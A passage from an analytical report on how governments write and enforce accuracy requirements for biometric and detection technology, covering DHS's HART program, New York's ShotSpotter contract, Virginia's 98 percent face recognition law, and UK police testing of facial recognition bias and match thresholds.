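HART was not working for most of the following decade, so it could not be held to these figures. The solicitation called for the first phase to be finished 18 months after work began. The department reset the program's cost and schedule in 2019, but the program missed the new schedule in 2020 and exceeded its cost limit for the first time. According to GAO's *Biometric Identity System* (2023), the next plan delayed the first capabilities by 33 months and included no estimate for completing the whole program.

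GAO later found that HART was meeting its revised schedule, which set the first working version for September 2026, seven years later than originally planned (Biometric Update, *DHS's biometric programs hampered by shifting priorities and budget shortfalls*). In March 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation for a more reliable schedule as open. Congress provided $271 million for fiscal year 2026 to the office that runs both databases (Biometric Update, *Congress deepens investment in DHS biometrics*).

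The delay makes it harder for the department to hold HART to its accuracy requirements. GAO warned that IDENT, the system HART is meant to replace, was overextended and at risk of failure. That gives the department a strong reason to accept HART even if it misses its accuracy figures, especially where those figures are ambiguous.

### Gunshot alerts in New York

New York's police department left false alarms out of its accuracy requirement for ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 sensors across the city that detect possible gunfire. When the sensors pick up a suspicious sound, an employee of the company reviews it, normally in under a minute, and alerts the police if it seems to be a gunshot. The company, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, has worked for the department since 2014. The city had paid it $45.4 million by June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit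 Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024).

When the department renewed the contract in 2021, it added a service level that requires the company to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it to within 25 meters. Shots from guns with silencers and from the smallest calibers don't count. If a borough falls below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the city receives a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough.

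The company's score comes from this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

"Alerts sent" includes every alert, whether or not anyone fired a gun. If the company mistakes a firework for a shot and alerts the police, its score goes up. A missed shooting lowers the score only if the police learn of it in some other way, such as a 911 call. The formula has no term for alerts that give the wrong location, although the 25-meter limit is part of the requirement.

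In February 2022, for example, a month before the target took effect, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 more, for a score of 78 percent. With the same 30 failures, it would have needed 270 alerts to reach 90 percent, even if the 165 extra alerts were all false alarms. The auditors don't accuse the company of padding its alerts, but doing so would have raised its score.

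The auditors compared the alerts with the shootings that police confirmed in eight sampled months to see how many alerts were real. Police count an alert as confirmed if they find evidence such as shell casings, video, a victim or a witness, or if someone also reports the shooting to 911.

| Month | Alerts | Confirmed shootings | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% |
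| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% |
| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |

The remaining 80 to 92 percent were not necessarily false alarms. In June 2023 police classed only 47 of the 940 alerts, or 5 percent, as unfounded, meaning they had found another cause such as firecrackers. Another 771 were unconfirmed, and some of those may have been real shots that hit nobody and left no trace officers could find. On these records, the share of false alarms that month could have been from 5 to 87 percent. A contract with a limit on false alarms would have required the police and the company to narrow that range.

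The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of the system, arguing that the count includes only what officers find at the scene and that later investigation may confirm more. The auditors replied that the department doesn't track those later confirmations, so nobody can check how many there are. The department also said that alerts bring officers to victims sooner and give a more precise location than a 911 call. The auditors' analysis gives this some support. In June 2023, officers responded to alerts an average of 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than to outdoor shootings reported by 911. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

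The company faced consequences for the errors the contract counted. Manhattan fell short of the accuracy requirement in 8 months of 2022, and the city took credits for two quarters. The company blamed noise, construction in Harlem and the density of buildings, and said it had moved and replaced sensors there. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90 percent.

In those same months, police confirmed a smaller share of alerts than in either month sampled in 2022. The sample is too small and too seasonal to establish that the company improved its score by sending weaker alerts. Better sensors could instead have picked up more real gunfire and more noise. The contract's score would have risen in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether the detector improved or only became less selective.

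The New York City Comptroller recommended that the police let the contract expire in December 2024 unless they first evaluated the system more thoroughly. The department answered that it did not have time to evaluate the system before the renewal and that losing it could endanger the public. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. The city renewed the contract that December for another three years.

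The department also complained that the auditors had asked for a better standard without proposing one. The complaint was fair, since requiring a minimum share of confirmed alerts would penalize the company for every real shot that left no evidence. A workable standard could instead cap the share of unfounded alerts, which the police already record. Alternatively, testers could fire test shots and play recordings of fireworks at known places and times, so that they know the right answer for each sound.

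### Why buyers count the error that costs them most

Whoever sets the match threshold has to decide which error matters more. Finklea, Harris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a report for Congress, that this depends on how the technology is used. A missed match in a police search may lose evidence, while a false positive in border verification may admit someone with an assumed identity.

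Agencies tend to emphasize the error that interferes with their own work. When a face search misses a match, the FBI loses a lead. FBI officials told GAO that even an occasional valuable lead from an inaccurate system was worth the time spent reviewing lists with no likely match. That comparison left out the burden on the people listed. Customs and Border Protection, whose job is to stop impostors, emphasized false positives instead. Finklea and colleagues noted that it published an estimated false positive rate of 0.0103 percent for its system for matching travelers' faces, but no false negative rate.

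In June 2023, New York police officers spent about 427 hours on alerts that they could not confirm, assuming one officer per alert. That is 3.5 hours for each confirmed shooting, or 13 hours for each confirmed shooting that no one had reported to 911. A police commander could reasonably decide that reaching a shooting the department would otherwise have missed is well worth 13 hours of officers' time. The department also told the auditors that it pays no overtime for the alerts because officers already on patrol handle them.

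This calculation leaves out the effects of false alerts on residents. Critics of ShotSpotter say that false alerts lead to over-policing in minority neighborhoods by sending officers to places where no crime has occurred. That harm doesn't appear in the department's budget, and residents had no part in writing the contract. A missed shooting, by contrast, can leave a victim without help and expose the department to public blame.

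Some errors are also easier to count, so cost is probably not the only reason. A 911 call often reveals a missed shooting, but a false alarm is harder to confirm because officers may find an empty street after a real shot too. This helps explain New York's formula but not the FBI's decision, since the bureau already had a test database of known people.

A requirement that counts only one type of error can be reasonable if something else controls the other type. The FBI relies on human reviewers for this, and a police force might accept many false alerts if it sends a single officer to look around quietly. But the buyer then needs to measure how well that control works. Otherwise the vendor can meet the requirement by reducing the errors it counts while increasing the others, as the vendor did in the invented police example when it lowered the match threshold to pass a retest.

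In Implementing Decision 2019/329, the European Commission set maximum rates for both wrong and missed matches in the EU's Entry/Exit System, a shared database of the fingerprints and faces of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Many countries' border guards use the same records, so a wrong match at one border can cause problems at another. That may have made it harder to write the specifications around the error that most concerned any one agency.

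## What happened when Virginia wrote a 98 percent accuracy requirement into law?

In 2022 Virginia wrote an accuracy requirement for police face recognition into law, so that no department or vendor could negotiate a lower one in a contract. The law covered the State Police and all local and campus police departments until it expired on July 1, 2026. No department reported any searches in 2023 or 2024, the first two years local police could use the technology under the law.

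### From a near ban to a requirement

A year earlier, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 537* (2021) had barred local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless another statute expressly allowed it. The ban took effect that July and did not apply to the State Police.

Several lawmakers saw the ban as a temporary measure that would give them time to study the technology, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Pressure to lift it grew after a series of killings in Northern Virginia, according to *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), published by the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security technology. Christian Quinn, a retired police major who had led an analysis unit in the region, told a committee that police had used face recognition in thousands of cases without a misidentification, though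 a police unit can count only the misidentifications it finds out about. He also described a case in which the technology had helped clear a man who was in jail.

The dispute did not follow party lines. Pope (2022) reported in *The debate over police use of facial recognition technology isn't over* that the opponents included the Republican speaker of the House and the chairman of the Black Caucus. The ACLU of Virginia argued that the technology had proved unreliable on Black and brown faces and that police could search without a warrant. The bill's sponsor, Democratic senator Scott Surovell, replied that Fairfax had run more than 12,000 searches and that courts could not handle so many warrant requests. Pope (2022) quoted him in *Despite some opposition facial recognition measure moves forward* as calling a warrant system "completely unworkable".

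Jay Leftwich, who led the effort in the House, argued instead that the State Police were already using face recognition. He told members in March 2022 that the only choice was whether they would do so with rules. The State Police later reported no searches for any part of that year. Majorities of both parties voted for the bill in each chamber, and it became law on April 27, 2022.

Besides the accuracy requirement, the law listed 14 permitted uses and barred police from tracking people in real time or citing a match in a warrant application. Each department had to publish its policy and report its searches every year. An operator who ran an unauthorized search committed a misdemeanor.

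### The wording of the requirement

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allowed the state's purchasing office, the Division of Purchases and Supply, to approve only software that NIST had evaluated. The algorithm had to achieve "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more NIST datasets relevant to its use, and show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Approved vendors had to submit NIST results every year confirming that they still complied.

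The demographic condition sets no numerical limit, doesn't specify which type of error should vary little between groups, and leaves out age. Suppose that an algorithm misses 0.5 percent of the people in one group and 1.5 percent in another. The vendor can correctly call this a gap of one percentage point, while a critic can correctly call it three times the miss rate. The law gives the purchasing office no basis for choosing between these measures.

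Many people were told the law was stricter than it was. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, both described the requirement as 98 percent accuracy across all demographic groups. The enacted text requires 98 percent only for a dataset as a whole. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 741* (2022), a committee version from February 2022, already had that wording, so it was not a last-minute change.

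The difference between the law's text and the summary's version can be large. If an algorithm finds 99 percent of the people in a group that makes up nine tenths of a dataset, and only 90 percent of everyone else, its overall rate is 98.1 percent. It passes under the law's text, even though it misses people in the smaller group ten times as often, but fails under the summary's version. The demographic condition might still have excluded it, but only if an official had decided that the gap was more than minimal.

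The requirement was also a low bar because a vendor could pass on its best set of photographs. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* noted that one dataset was enough and warned that the bill's weaknesses could especially harm people of color.

### From the statute to an approved list

The purchasing office made the requirement stricter when applying it. The Virginia Department of General Services, which includes the office, stated in a June 30, 2025 directive that every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent accuracy on at least five of NIST's verification datasets or three of its identification datasets. The directive repeats the demographic condition without adding a number.

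Police use face recognition for identification, and the statute defines the technology that way, yet an algorithm can qualify on verification results alone. Accuracy in verification does not guarantee accuracy in a search of a large database, so it is doubtful that verification datasets are "relevant to the application", as the statute requires.

For identification, the list's heading cites NIST results at "R=1, T=0". R=1 means that a search counts as a success only if the right person is ranked first, which is a tougher test than the FBI's, where the person could appear anywhere among 50 candidates. T=0 means that the match threshold is zero, so the software returns candidates for every search. The false positive rate is then 100 percent for every algorithm, as with the FBI's lists of 50, and the purchasing office counts only misses.

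Suppose police run 12,000 searches at this setting, about as many as Surovell attributed to Fairfax, and half are for people in the database. An algorithm that just meets the 98 percent accuracy requirement puts the right person first in 5,880 of those 6,000 searches. The first candidate is the wrong person in the other 120 and in all 6,000 searches for people not in the database, so 51 percent of the first candidates are wrong.

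This would do little harm if officers reliably rejected the wrong candidates. The law relied on them to do so, and the State Police had to write a procedure for a second examiner to confirm each finding. But the state set no accuracy requirement for the examiners, even though the directive warns that fair results also depend on trained examiners and sound investigation.

The list names at least 15 algorithms from ten developers, including Idemia, Innovatrics, Corsight AI and Clearview AI, which is known for collecting photographs of faces from the internet. Approval covers the algorithm but not the photographs a company searches, although the size and quality of that collection affect how often the software finds the right person. The directive states that a place on the list is not an endorsement, and NIST attaches the same disclaimer to its results.

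### Which version do the police have?

The listing applies to a specific version, such as "idemia-011", and the directive leaves it to each police department to confirm with its vendor that it has that version. The state does not test the installed system. A department without technical staff has little choice but to accept the vendor's answer.

The State Police's records illustrate the difficulty of knowing which version of an algorithm is in use. They bought their system from DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from another company, Rank One Computing. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) summarizes their annual reports. The 2022 report lists the algorithm as RankOne-014, which updated automatically during routine maintenance. The 2023 and 2024 reports both give the software version as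 2.4.4, but one lists the algorithm as RankOne-01 and the other as RankOne-015. "RankOne-01" may be a typing error. Still, NIST scores exact versions, and with automatic updates a department can confirm its version one month and be running another the next.

The yearly evidence from vendors may not solve this either, because NIST may never retest an older algorithm on new photographs, and the vendor might then have only the original score to submit. The law set penalties for police operators but no fine for a vendor whose product fell below 98 percent, and no procedure for departments already using that product.

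### Did 98 percent exclude anyone?

The approved list is a poor guide to how many products the accuracy requirement excluded, because it includes only those that passed. A missing algorithm may have failed, or the purchasing office may never have reviewed it, though police can request a review. The state also excludes vendors that its information security policy bars from contracts, however accurate their products are.

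NIST's older results suggest that leading companies would have little trouble meeting the requirement. In NIST's 2018 tests, four years before Virginia's law, the algorithm that the FBI later chose put the right person first in more than 98 percent of searches.

The same 98 percent requirement would have been extremely strict at a higher match threshold. In a 2021 NIST comparison that limited false positives to one in a thousand searches, even the two best algorithms missed too many people to reach 98 percent. Virginia chose a match threshold of zero, so many products could meet the requirement.

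The choice of photographs matters almost as much. A 98 percent requirement would have excluded much of the market if it had been applied to NIST's badly framed pictures from traveler kiosks. Virginia lets a vendor qualify on any three identification datasets, so a vendor can leave out its kiosk results.

The industry's reaction also suggests that it did not expect the law to exclude it from the market. The Security Industry Association welcomed the requirement and described NIST's program as the world standard for independent testing, but acknowledged that NIST did not certify any level of accuracy. The association's members had a strong reason to prefer almost any accuracy requirement to a ban, so their support is only weak evidence that 98 percent was easy to reach.

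### Two years without a reported search

The 2022 law required the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services to study how police had used face recognition and to report by November 2025. The department found no reported use to study. Local and campus police departments reported none for 2023 or 2024, and the State Police, who had the software, reported no searches from 2022 through 2024. The State Police discontinued the software in March 2024 and had not adopted a replacement by April 2025.

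In May and June 2025 the department surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why. Of the 154 that gave usable responses, 151 said they had not used face recognition, even through another agency or a commercial service. Three said they had, but none of them had reported it publicly. Two had withheld their data to protect ongoing investigations, which the law allowed, and the third didn't know it had to report.

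Of the 151 departments that had not used the technology, 132 had never considered it. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not considering face recognition | Departments | Share of the 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough money | 67 | 51% |
| Never thought of it | 57 | 43% |
| Not enough staff | 37 | 28% |
| Not useful for their investigations | 22 | 17% |
| Other reasons | 11 | 8% |
| Difficulty with the reporting guide | 5 | 4% |
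| Difficulty with the State Police's model policy | 3 | 2% |

Another 19 departments had considered face recognition and decided against it, and 13 of them cited cost. Of the 132 that had never considered it, 26 thought they might do so within the next two years.

These answers are good evidence that reported use was rare and that most departments had practical reasons for this, but they are weaker evidence that there was no unreported use. Thirty-five departments didn't respond, and a chief may not know about a search that one detective ran. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services also doesn't mention surveying sheriffs' offices, although the purchasing directive was addressed to both sheriffs and police chiefs.

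The survey also can't show whether the accuracy requirement discouraged anyone, because the reasons respondents could choose from included neither the approved list nor the 98 percent requirement. In a written comment, one department called the technology's accuracy and cost "a great concern". Another objected to the risk that the law would change rather than to any particular rule, writing that "I will not expend tax dollars on unknown moves by the legislature." That objection was reasonable, since the law was due to expire in 2026 and a new system might have become illegal soon after a department paid for it.

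Surovell's figure of 12,000 searches in Fairfax shows how much use had fallen since before the ban. The accuracy requirement probably did not cause the drop, because the ban had already stopped local searches and departments needed money, staff and a published policy to start again.

The lack of searches also limits how much the law could have influenced vendors. If hardly any department was buying, a company had few sales to gain in Virginia by improving an algorithm from 97 to 98 percent. The study was supposed to examine how accurately the systems identified people from different demographic groups, but the department had no data, so it made no recommendations on that or anything else.

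### Other states

The Security Industry Association called Virginia the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police face recognition. California considered a similar clause the following year in Assembly Bill 642. The bill proposed 98 percent true positives on at least two NIST datasets "relevant to investigative applications", according to the California Globe's *Facial Recognition Legislation in California*. That is stricter than Virginia's clause because it required a second dataset and would make it harder to qualify on verification results.

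The California Police Chiefs Association supported the bill. Local News Matters' *Bill would establish limits for how far police can go* (2023) describes the requirement as "a 98 percent level of accuracy for a match". The true positive rate does not guarantee that 98 of every 100 matches would be right, as the 12,000 searches in the earlier example illustrate, but a reader could easily conclude that from the article's wording.

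The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) requires an agency to file a notice of intent with its oversight authority before it develops, buys or uses a face recognition service. The authority can then ask about accuracy, but if it doesn't object, the agency can still buy a product with a poor score. Colorado and Washington also restrict the use of face recognition on people engaged in protest or other lawful activity, where a more accurate algorithm could do more harm.

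Elsewhere, the main choice was whether to ban facial recognition. Vermont banned police from using it in 2020, then in 2021 exempted software for investigating child sexual exploitation. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) linked the retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by developers. An accuracy requirement can help lawmakers justify lifting a ban, whether or not it excludes any product.

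### The requirement expires

The legislature wrote the law with an expiry date and let it lapse on July 1, 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the section on campus police returning to its 2021 wording that day. The same expiry clause applies to local police, who again need express permission from a statute to buy or deploy face recognition.

The effect on the State Police was the opposite, because the ban had never covered them and their section of the code, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, existed only because of the 2022 law. When it expired, the accuracy requirement and the limits on how they could search no longer applied. Surovell had described their position before 2022 as "wide open, except for the Constitution", and they would be in that position again if they adopted a new system.

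A broader bill might have filled part of the gap by requiring model policies and training for police use of AI and surveillance technology. In February 2026, a House committee postponed it to 2027, according to the bill tracker PRIA. The bill's summary includes no accuracy requirement for face recognition.

Local police may soon get face recognition technology without buying it. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported in June that the Department of Homeland Security plans to issue them an app that federal immigration agents use. Virginia's 2022 law applied to any face recognition that police used, so its 98 percent requirement would have covered this app too. The restored ban covers technology that local police "purchase or deploy", and the courts would have to decide whether opening a federal app on a phone counts as deploying it.

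## Have demographic tests changed which systems governments buy and how they run them?

Virginia required "minimal" variation between demographic groups but set no numerical limit, although NIST had published detailed figures on such variation more than two years earlier. A demographic differential is a difference in error rates between groups defined by race, sex or age. A buyer who knows a product's differentials can choose another product, or run the same one at a match threshold where they do less harm. Police in the UK have tried both. They adopted a stricter match threshold in 2024 but abandoned it the next month because it produced fewer leads.

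### NIST's 2019 report

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. The mugshot records listed each person's race, and the researchers used country of birth as a substitute for the other photographs. They kept each algorithm's match threshold fixed and compared its error rates across groups.

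False positive rates varied far more between demographic groups than miss rates did. The false positive rate in the worst-affected group was often 10 times the rate in the least affected, and sometimes more than 100 times, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. False positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women generally had more of them than men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

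The algorithms also differed widely. Some identification algorithms had false positive differentials too small for NIST to detect. This was probably the most useful result for buyers, because it meant some products already avoided the problem.

False positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups in NIST's more recent figures. As of March 2025, the top-performing system's false positive rate was 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists, and CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, repeats it in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

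A ratio this large doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. If its false positive rate is one in a million for the men, the rate for the women is 358 in a million, or about 1 in 2,800. Another product might have rates of 1 in 1,000 for the men and 1 in 100 for the women. Its ratio is only 10, but it wrongly matches the women about 28 times as often as the first product. A contract that limited only the ratio would favor the worse product.

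False match rates have fallen at some companies. Cognitec, which supplies face recognition to UK police, reduced its rate for West African women aged 65 and over from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 0.5 percent in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police benefit from such an improvement only if they install the newer software.

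### A court makes testing the buyer's job

In the UK, pressure to test for bias came from a court. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. According to Computer Weekly, the case arose from the force's use of the technology at a protest against an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, in part because it had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate.

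The force had never tested the software for unacceptable bias by race or sex, or had anyone independent do so. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges accepted that a company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the force could not meet its own legal duty by relying on the company. They did not find that the software was biased.

After this ruling, a police force could no longer rely on a vendor's assurance. It needed either the right to test a product or a laboratory that could test it. But the judges set no limit on how large a difference between demographic groups could be, so a force that found one still had to decide what to do about it.

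South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, test the NEC software they used. The Metropolitan Police collected photographs for the test in 2022. The laboratory then reused them to test the software that police across the country use to search for suspects.

### The test of the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police search it with pictures of unknown people from sources such as security cameras, phones and social media. They run about 25,000 searches a month on a Cognitec algorithm, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, bought the algorithm and commissioned the test in the winter of 2023.

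For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They mixed the volunteers' photographs into a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not in it.

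With no match threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. An accuracy requirement like Virginia's, which counts only misses at a threshold of zero, would have shown almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared when the testers applied a threshold and counted false positives.

| Match threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, Black women |
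|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black subjects was 5.5 percent, almost 140 times the rate for white subjects. At 0.7 it was only about four times as high, because the rate for white subjects had risen proportionally more. An agency could therefore reduce the ratio by lowering the threshold, even though the rate for Black subjects would rise to 51 percent and the gap between the groups would widen from about 5 percentage points to 39. A demographic condition needs to specify which of these measures it limits, and at which match threshold.

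Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false positives in this test but increased misses from 1 percent to about 8 percent. At that threshold, the software missed 2 percent of Asian subjects, 9 percent of white subjects and 13 percent of Black subjects. The change still removed the more direct harm, because these misses do not put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

A setting of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures. It kept the true positive rate above 97 percent and reduced the overall false positive rate to 0.2 percent. The false positive rate was still 1.2 percent for Black women, compared with zero for white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at this setting too small to assess as statistically significant.

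The laboratory counts a system as equitable if results do not vary between groups, or if the variation is not statistically significant or has no real consequence for the people affected. A small test is less likely to find that a real difference is statistically significant, so a careless buyer or a self-interested vendor could get a better verdict by testing fewer people. The laboratory acknowledged that fewer volunteers would have weakened its own test. A contract that requires "no significant differential" should therefore also state how many people from each group the tester must include.

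### Who appears on the list of suspects

Who appears in the results also depends on whose pictures police submit, because the software usually returns someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person pictured. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a match threshold of 0.7, the share of Black women among the wrong top candidates would fall from 37 percent to 9 percent if the pictures matched the profile of people arrested in England and Wales instead of including each group equally. The laboratory concluded that the choice of pictures can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

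Even so, its arrest figures show that the algorithm would add a large disparity of its own. If police searched for people in proportion to arrests, the wrong top candidates at that setting would look like this:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
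| White men | 69% | 29% |

White men would account for more than two thirds of the searches but less than a third of the wrong candidates. Asian men's share of the wrong candidates would be almost four times their share of the searches. A force could therefore submit pictures without any bias of its own and still give its investigators a disproportionate number of Asian and Black candidates.

### A stricter setting for one month

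Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the country, then ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month.

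At 25,000 searches a month, the change would reduce searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher setting had greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. It also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced little of use.

The police may have lost real leads, because a setting that missed 8 percent of people in the laboratory could miss many more in practice. The laboratory used clear photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and warned that scores can change with image quality, so a threshold may need adjusting for the pictures police use. A blurred picture from a shop camera, for example, may score low even when compared with a photograph of the right person.

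But the fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many real leads the police lost, because a "possible match" may be the wrong person. Some of the missing matches must have been false, since removing false matches was the reason for the change. In Scotland, about 2 percent of 4,006 searches in 2023–24 produced a positive match or a lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The police could have rerun a sample of solved cases at both settings and counted how often each found the right person, which would have been a much better basis for the decision than the number of candidates returned.

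Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that incorrect matches also waste police time. Liberty (2025), a civil rights group, criticized the police for continuing to roll out a system they knew was biased. The APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces, described "a concerning in-built bias".

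The Home Office and the police refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which match threshold was in use. The Home Office disclosed, however, that at that threshold the software returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches for someone in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99 percent only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black subjects was at least 5.5 percent. The police were therefore probably using a threshold at which false positive rates differed widely between demographic groups. The Home Office described the problem as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

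Few outsiders could object at the time. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not learn of it until late November 2025. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

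A demographic condition in the purchase contract might not have prevented the reversal, because Cognitec did not choose the setting. A chief constable sets it for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Someone with authority over the police would have had to require them to keep the stricter setting.

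### The case for relying on human review

The police and the Home Office argued that people, rather than the software, decide whether a match is right. A trained user examines the results and passes a likely match to an investigator, who must look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database. If this review works well, a false positive takes up some of an officer's time, and the person in the photograph may never know about it.

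In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published an inspection that the government had commissioned after the laboratory's test. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed further evidence before acting. Others made too few checks, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several people, which made reliable matches less likely.

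These findings weaken the main argument for the lower match threshold. The police had accepted more false matches because they expected officers to catch them, but the inspectors found that some officers did not know this was their job. Poor record keeping also makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. CaraComp notes that forces did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

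The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but they did not conclude that the police should stop using the technology. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed their recognition of its "exciting possibilities". In the year to March 2026, UK police ran 291,341 searches of this type, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, compared with 56 percent before the 2024 change, although the two figures may not cover the same searches.

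### Replacing the algorithm

The Home Office's longer-term response was to buy a different algorithm, from the French biometrics company Idemia, for a new national face matching service. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the selection criteria included how well each bidder's algorithm performed in the Home Office's own test environment. This is a stronger purchasing condition than a vendor's rank in NIST's tables, because the buyer could compare the algorithms under conditions it controlled.

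It is less clear how much the demographic results influenced the choice, since the Home Office does not say how much weight it gave them or whether a bidder could lose because of them. The National Physical Laboratory tested the version the Home Office had selected for use, so its test seems to have checked the choice rather than determined it. The laboratory found settings at which the algorithm was highly accurate with no significant demographic variation.

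Officials have described this result in two ways. The *Summary* attributes the lack of significant variation to particular settings, while a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm itself "has no statistically significant bias". The difference matters because police can change the settings. The Home Office expects to recommend settings based on the tests, but it treats later changes as operational policy for the police to decide. If officers find that the recommended setting returns too few leads, they could ask for a lower one, as they did in 2024.

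The new algorithm has been slow to reach the police. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. On March 25, 2026, minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the tests would take place "in the coming months" and would inform decisions about a rollout. The government had committed £26 million to the new system. No national rollout appears to have been announced by early December, and the inspectors' finding of continuing bias suggests that many searches still used the old software.

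Upgrading the software may have been a simpler remedy. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which dates from 2020, and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. The company's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, told Biometric Update that the upgrades had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". She has an interest in defending the product, but NIST's figures also show an improvement for another recent Cognitec algorithm, which she says falls between the police's version and the newest one in both accuracy and bias.

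The police in New South Wales, Australia, went even longer without an upgrade. They licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it in 2025 without giving an official reason. They replaced it with an in-house adaptation of open-source software. Biometric Update suggested that vendors or regulators could insist on contracts that limit how long old versions can be used. In both countries, regular upgrades could have reduced the demographic differentials much sooner.

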